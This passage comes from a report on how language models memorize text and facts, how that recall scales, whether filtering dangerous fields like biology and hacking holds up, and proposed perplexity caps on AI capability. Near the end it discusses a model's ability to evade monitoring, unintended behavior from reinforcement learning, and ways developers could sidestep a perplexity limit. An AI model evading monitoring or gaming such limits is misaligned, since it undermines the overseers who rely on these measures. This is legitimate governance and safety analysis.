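Knowledge of a removable field can also overlap with the general knowledge in the core. Text on the removed topics improved GRAM's general performance when training on it could update the shared parameters, and a model learns part of any field that a developer might want to remove from general text. Cybersecurity is an awkward case because attacking software takes much of the same skill as writing it, and a GRAM model keeps its programming ability in the core. Switching off a module trained on security papers would remove terminology and published techniques, but perhaps not much of the ability to find a flaw in a program. Cloud and colleagues make a similar point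 about biology, which includes much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon. They hope that routing can be more selective than filtering, but accept that removing one ability may necessarily harm others that depend on it.

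## What the evidence predicts for frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, are much larger than nearly all the models in these experiments, so forecasting what they will memorize means extending trends beyond the sizes researchers have tested. Recall of exact text has the best-known formula but is also one of the hardest things to forecast.

### Why the 2022 line fails at the frontier

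The GPT-Neo models completed 19 percentage points more of Carlini and colleagues' balanced sample for every tenfold increase in parameters. The model with 1.3 billion parameters completed about 40 percent, so the line for a model with N parameters is

share extractable (%) ≈ 40 + 19 × log₁₀(N / 1.3 billion).

The line reaches 100 percent at about 1.9 trillion parameters, and Li has already tested an open model with 1.6 trillion. The trend must flatten before it reaches 100 percent, but this is a minor problem. An S-shaped curve that can never exceed 100 percent stays within about 2 points of the line at the four sizes Carlini and colleagues tested. At a trillion parameters, the curve predicts 87 percent, compared with 95 percent for the line.

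The choice of sample matters far more. The balanced sample is full of heavily duplicated passages. In the random sample, the smallest model completed 4 percent of the passages and the largest 7 percent, and a straight line through those two figures gives only about 11 percent at a trillion parameters. That estimate is rough, but it shows that the forecast for the same models can be 95 percent or 11 percent, depending on which passages the researchers sample.

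Both forecasts also assume that the training data stay the same while the model grows. The Pile has roughly 200 billion tokens, at about four bytes per token. One pass gives the smallest GPT-Neo model about 1,650 tokens per parameter and the largest about 34, so the largest had 48 times as much capacity for the same text. Frontier developers usually increase the data too. Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or 37 per parameter, so it had about as much capacity per token as the largest GPT-Neo model, despite being 67 times its size. If capacity per token were all that mattered, the two models would recall about the same share of their data.

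### Repeated passes, synthetic text and sparse designs

Developers who run short of good text may train on it several times, and this repetition can affect recall more than model size does. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, models with 70 billion parameters recalled about ten times as much after six passes as after one. Recall would be lower after ordinary pretraining, because the experiment tested the models right after they trained on the text. Still, a developer who repeats a small collection of books should expect much more recall of those books than they would forecast from model size alone.

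Training on synthetic text, which another model has written, probably reduces memorization of the source's exact wording. Wei and colleagues could still recover personal details from models that had seen only paraphrased biographies. A developer who replaces an article with ten paraphrases would therefore probably get a model that can state the article's facts but can't recite its text. The model would still be able to recite any famous lines in the article, because they appear in many other documents.

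Sparse designs lower the forecast, though not by much. Kimi K2.5 and MiMo-V2-Pro each have about a trillion parameters, but Nikolić found that they recall famous texts about as well as smaller dense models do. Using those smaller sizes in the 2022 formula lowers the forecast by about 3 points for Kimi K2.5 and 13 for MiMo-V2-Pro.

The safest forecast is that a larger dense model trained on the same text in the same way will recite more of it, especially passages with many copies. Near-complete recall of the most famous books should continue unless developers remove or dilute the copies. A passage that appears once in the middle of a long training run should rarely come out word for word if it isn't repeated later. The evidence doesn't support any particular memorization rate for a commercial model whose data and size are secret.

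### What developers' own tests can detect

Some developers measure recall themselves when they release a model. Google tested VaultGemma on about a million training passages and found none that the model could complete. VaultGemma also has a mathematical privacy guarantee. For a model without one, the same result would be weaker evidence than it seems that the model had memorized little.

If a developer tests a million random passages and finds no recall, the true rate is probably below about 3 in a million (with 95 percent confidence). A dataset of 15 trillion tokens contains 300 billion passages of 50 tokens, so up to 900,000 of them could still be extractable. Random samples can also miss famous books. One copy of the first Harry Potter novel fills about 2,000 such passages, so a random sample of a million has only about a 1 in 150 chance of including any of them. A model could therefore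 have a low average rate and still be able to recite the whole novel. Detecting this requires a separate test on chosen works, like the one by Cooper and colleagues.

### Predicting which passages a model will memorize

A developer would like to know before an expensive training run which passages the finished model will recite. Biderman and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, tried two kinds of predictor on the Pythia models: smaller models and early checkpoints, which are copies of the large model saved partway through training. They measured precision, the share of predicted passages that the large model did memorize, and coverage, the share of its memorized passages that the predictor found. (Statisticians call coverage "recall", which would be confusing here.)

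Precision was high, but coverage was low for every predictor that took much less compute than the full run. A checkpoint of the 12-billion-parameter model, saved after 23 million training sequences, had lower coverage than the finished 6.9-billion-parameter model. The smaller model still took more than half as much compute as the larger one, because it trained on the same data.

Low coverage is partly unavoidable, because a smaller model can only flag passages it has memorized. In Carlini and colleagues' random sample, the smallest model could have flagged at most four-sevenths of what the largest recalled, even with no false predictions. Prashanth and colleagues found that memorization of rare text grows fastest with model size, so the missed passages probably include a high share of rare text, which a privacy team would most want to be warned about.

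Later research gives some reason to think that early checkpoints contain more information than this test picked up. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) tracks Pythia's recall token by token instead of requiring 32 correct tokens in a row. By step 10,000, about 7 percent of the way through training, greedy decoding already produced more than 80 percent of the text that the model would later recite. That was almost double the figure for control passages, so the exact-match test detects this learning late.

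But those passages were selected because the model eventually memorized them. A forecast also requires knowing how many other passages showed equally strong signs of memorization at step 10,000 but weren't memorized in the end. A model can't memorize a passage before seeing it, so the early signal probably works best for text with copies throughout the data.

*A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a classifier that uses a model's internal signals to predict whether the model has memorized each token. Its accuracy per token was at least 80 percent and rose with model size, although predicting a whole sequence correctly was harder. The method needs signals from the large model itself, so it can detect memorization but not forecast it before training.

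*Position* (2026), which argues for more research on how models change during training, still lists the forecasting problem as open. It says a theory would have to combine how much capacity the model has left, how well it already handles language, and what other text competes for that capacity at that stage. A small model or an early checkpoint differs from the finished large model in all three respects. The paper also cites evidence that later checkpoints memorize unfamiliar sequences more readily, which fits Nguyen and colleagues' account of practice.

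### Facts

Recall of facts is easier to forecast than recall of exact wording, because a fact can appear in many forms and researchers can ask a model about it directly. In Li's measurements, the best recent ones, the share of correct answers rose with the logarithm of model size, regardless of the model's age. If that continues, each tenfold increase in parameters will add roughly the same number of percentage points to the score on a mixed set of questions, with most of the gain on obscure ones.

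Capacity alone is unlikely to limit how many facts a frontier model can store about well-documented subjects. Zhao and colleagues extracted 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia. If each fact takes 30 bits (an assumed figure) and a model stores 2 bits per parameter, they would all fit into about 800 million parameters, less than a thousandth of a trillion-parameter model. Sufficient exposure is harder to achieve, because Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed about 1,000 exposures per fact to store 2 bits per parameter, and many true facts appear only a handful of times in the training set.

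A developer can therefore raise a model's factual recall without enlarging it, by also training it on paraphrases of texts that contain the facts. Li's measurements suggest that the methods developers have used haven't raised recall much for a given model size, at least on average. Size could still be a poor guide to how much a model recalls about a subject its developer chose to emphasize.

### Rare skills

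The forecast is least certain for rare skills, because a test on a small model can give a false negative. Huang and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a small model might lack something that a larger one has learned. The small model may be undertrained, in which case more data would let it catch up, or common material may crowd the skill out however long the model trains. In the second case, a developer who trains a small model on a new dataset and finds no sign of a skill has learned almost nothing about whether a model a hundred times larger would learn it.

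In the simplified model by Huang and colleagues, a rare feature survives once its utility, π × λ, matches that of the weakest common feature the model has room for. Suppose the utility of the N-th common feature is proportional to N^(−a). The required width is then

N ∝ (π × λ)^(−1/a).

With a = 2, a tenfold increase in the frequency of the skill has the same effect as making the model about 3.2 times wider. With a = 1.5, it has the same effect as making the model 4.6 times wider. Nobody knows the value of a in real language models, and their skills overlap, so we can predict only the direction of the effect with any confidence.

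In the simplified experiments, only sufficiently wide models learned tasks that made up 0.25 percent of the data. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* concludes that developers could put more examples of a skill into the data instead of enlarging the model. A small model trained on a large share of chemistry or hacking examples could therefore have skills that a general model of the same size lacks, and a rule that applies only above a certain number of parameters would not cover it.

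More frequent examples can substitute for model size only when someone has thought of the skill and can supply the examples. Skills that nobody planned still require a larger model, and a safety team is most likely to overlook those. The same relation between frequency and size suggests a better small-scale test, in which a developer deliberately raises the frequency of a worrying skill in a small model's data. If the small model learns the skill, a large model might learn it at the ordinary frequency. This is an inference from the simplified model, which the OLMo experiments support only up to 4 billion parameters.

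### Whether filtering will still work

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size in language models up to 1.8 billion parameters and protein models up to 3 billion. O'Brien and colleagues found a clear gap at 6.9 billion. The gap should persist in frontier models, because filtering has a larger effect on a model that would otherwise have learned more about the field.

Researchers worry about the text that a filter misses. If one token in 50,000 in a dataset of 15 trillion is missed text on the forget domain, the model trains on 300 million tokens of it. That is as much as O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. A model would probably learn less from the missed text than from their material, because the missed text would be mostly passing mentions and is spread through the whole training run. But larger models retain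 scattered examples better. A filtered frontier model may therefore have more knowledge of the forget domain than today's small filtered models, even if it has much less than its unfiltered counterpart.

These gaps also apply to models that have to answer from memory. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on biology questions when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Glarou and Jaggi brought a filtered model's loss back to normal by fine-tuning it on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers. Some commercial models accept prompts several times that long. The comparison is loose because reading a text doesn't change the weights, but a user can give such a model several textbooks without any fine-tuning.

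A frontier model can search, judge which of fifty documents matters, and work through an unfamiliar paper step by step, and filtering removes none of those abilities. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on closed-book tests should hold or grow with size, while the gap in what they can help somebody do should shrink as search and reasoning improve. How fast it shrinks is unknown, because none of these experiments tested a filtered model of frontier size with search tools.

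A developer can block or monitor searches on a forget domain only while the model runs on the developer's own servers. Someone who downloads the weights can attach any search tool. For open models, filtering therefore mainly means that an attacker has to know what to look for and find good documents, which is a real obstacle for a beginner but a small one for a specialist.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI

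If parameter count is a poor basis for rules, developers need another measure. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, the exponential of the loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that progress in AI comes mostly from training better compressors, and that a model compresses text exactly as well as it predicts it. Under this proposal, developers would agree on a first limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone.

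Eight days later, on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, built on this in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify what happens if a developer violates a limit.

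A limit of this kind might apply soon. Pachocki, whom Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity (the same quantity as the loss) of about 0.68 to 0.70. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from OpenAI's data that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Models would cross Pachocki's range in about seven weeks at the faster rate, or eleven months at the slower one. The acceleration may be partly an artifact of OpenAI's small test set, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this.

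Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, summarizes these drawbacks.

The first drawback is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks developers could make their loss look worse with almost no sacrifice, and that a limit would push them toward more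 reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behavior. Kaplan would also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Across 19 open reasoning models, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with equal perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. By that estimate, a cap could at most halve the rate of progress. A real cap might slow it less, because developers would shift their effort to whatever the cap doesn't cover.

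Comparing models from different developers is also difficult because developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose a model needs 40 nats to encode a sentence. Its loss is 2.0 per token if its vocabulary splits the sentence into 20 tokens, but 1.6 if it splits it into 25, although the model predicts the sentence equally well. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which would make them seem closer to any limit. Dividing by the number of characters would fix this, and Ivanov made a correction of this kind.

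### How much of perplexity is recall

Perplexity depends on everything that helps a model predict the next token, including grammar, reasoning, facts and memorized wording. Ivanov used text from after the training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the test documents themselves. OpenAI used code from its own codebase that it had held out of training. Memorized text can still help in both cases, because new documents quote old ones and code is full of standard snippets, which even small models reproduce.

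Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of the test tokens belong to familiar snippets, and that memorizing them cuts the loss on those tokens from 1.0 to 0.1. The average loss falls by 0.045, which equals two years of OpenAI's progress at the slower rate. If a model instead learns a specialist field that makes up 0.1 percent of the test text, and its loss on that text falls by 0.5, the average falls by only 0.0005, or about one day of progress at the faster rate. A model could therefore gain or lose a whole field of dangerous knowledge without a visible change in perplexity, especially if the test set consists of code. This means a limit on perplexity can't replace tests for particular kinds of knowledge, and filtering out such a field would do almost nothing to keep a model within the limit.

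The edit by Merullo and colleagues is the best evidence that recall does much to lower perplexity on ordinary text. It spared logical reasoning but erased about nine-tenths of the larger model's advantage in perplexity. Some of that loss could come from general damage, so nine-tenths overestimates the share due to recall. Still, the result shows that two models with similar perplexity can differ widely in reasoning, even before reinforcement learning.

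The evidence also points to a way around a perplexity limit that would be hard to call cheating. A developer could train a model to look facts up in a database, as Zhao and colleagues did, instead of storing them in its weights. Tested without the database, the model would predict text worse and so be further from breaching the limit. With the database, it might be just as capable, and the developer could truthfully say that the design makes knowledge easier to correct and delete. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a more extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable despite having infinite perplexity, but an auditor would spot the trick at once.

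Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal, because an imperfect standard could be a starting point for a better one and would gain some time. They think it needs competent outside auditors. They would also limit research on more efficient training methods, since a developer could otherwise save up improvements and use them all at once when the limit loosens. For a model with a database, the auditors would have to measure perplexity both with and without the database.
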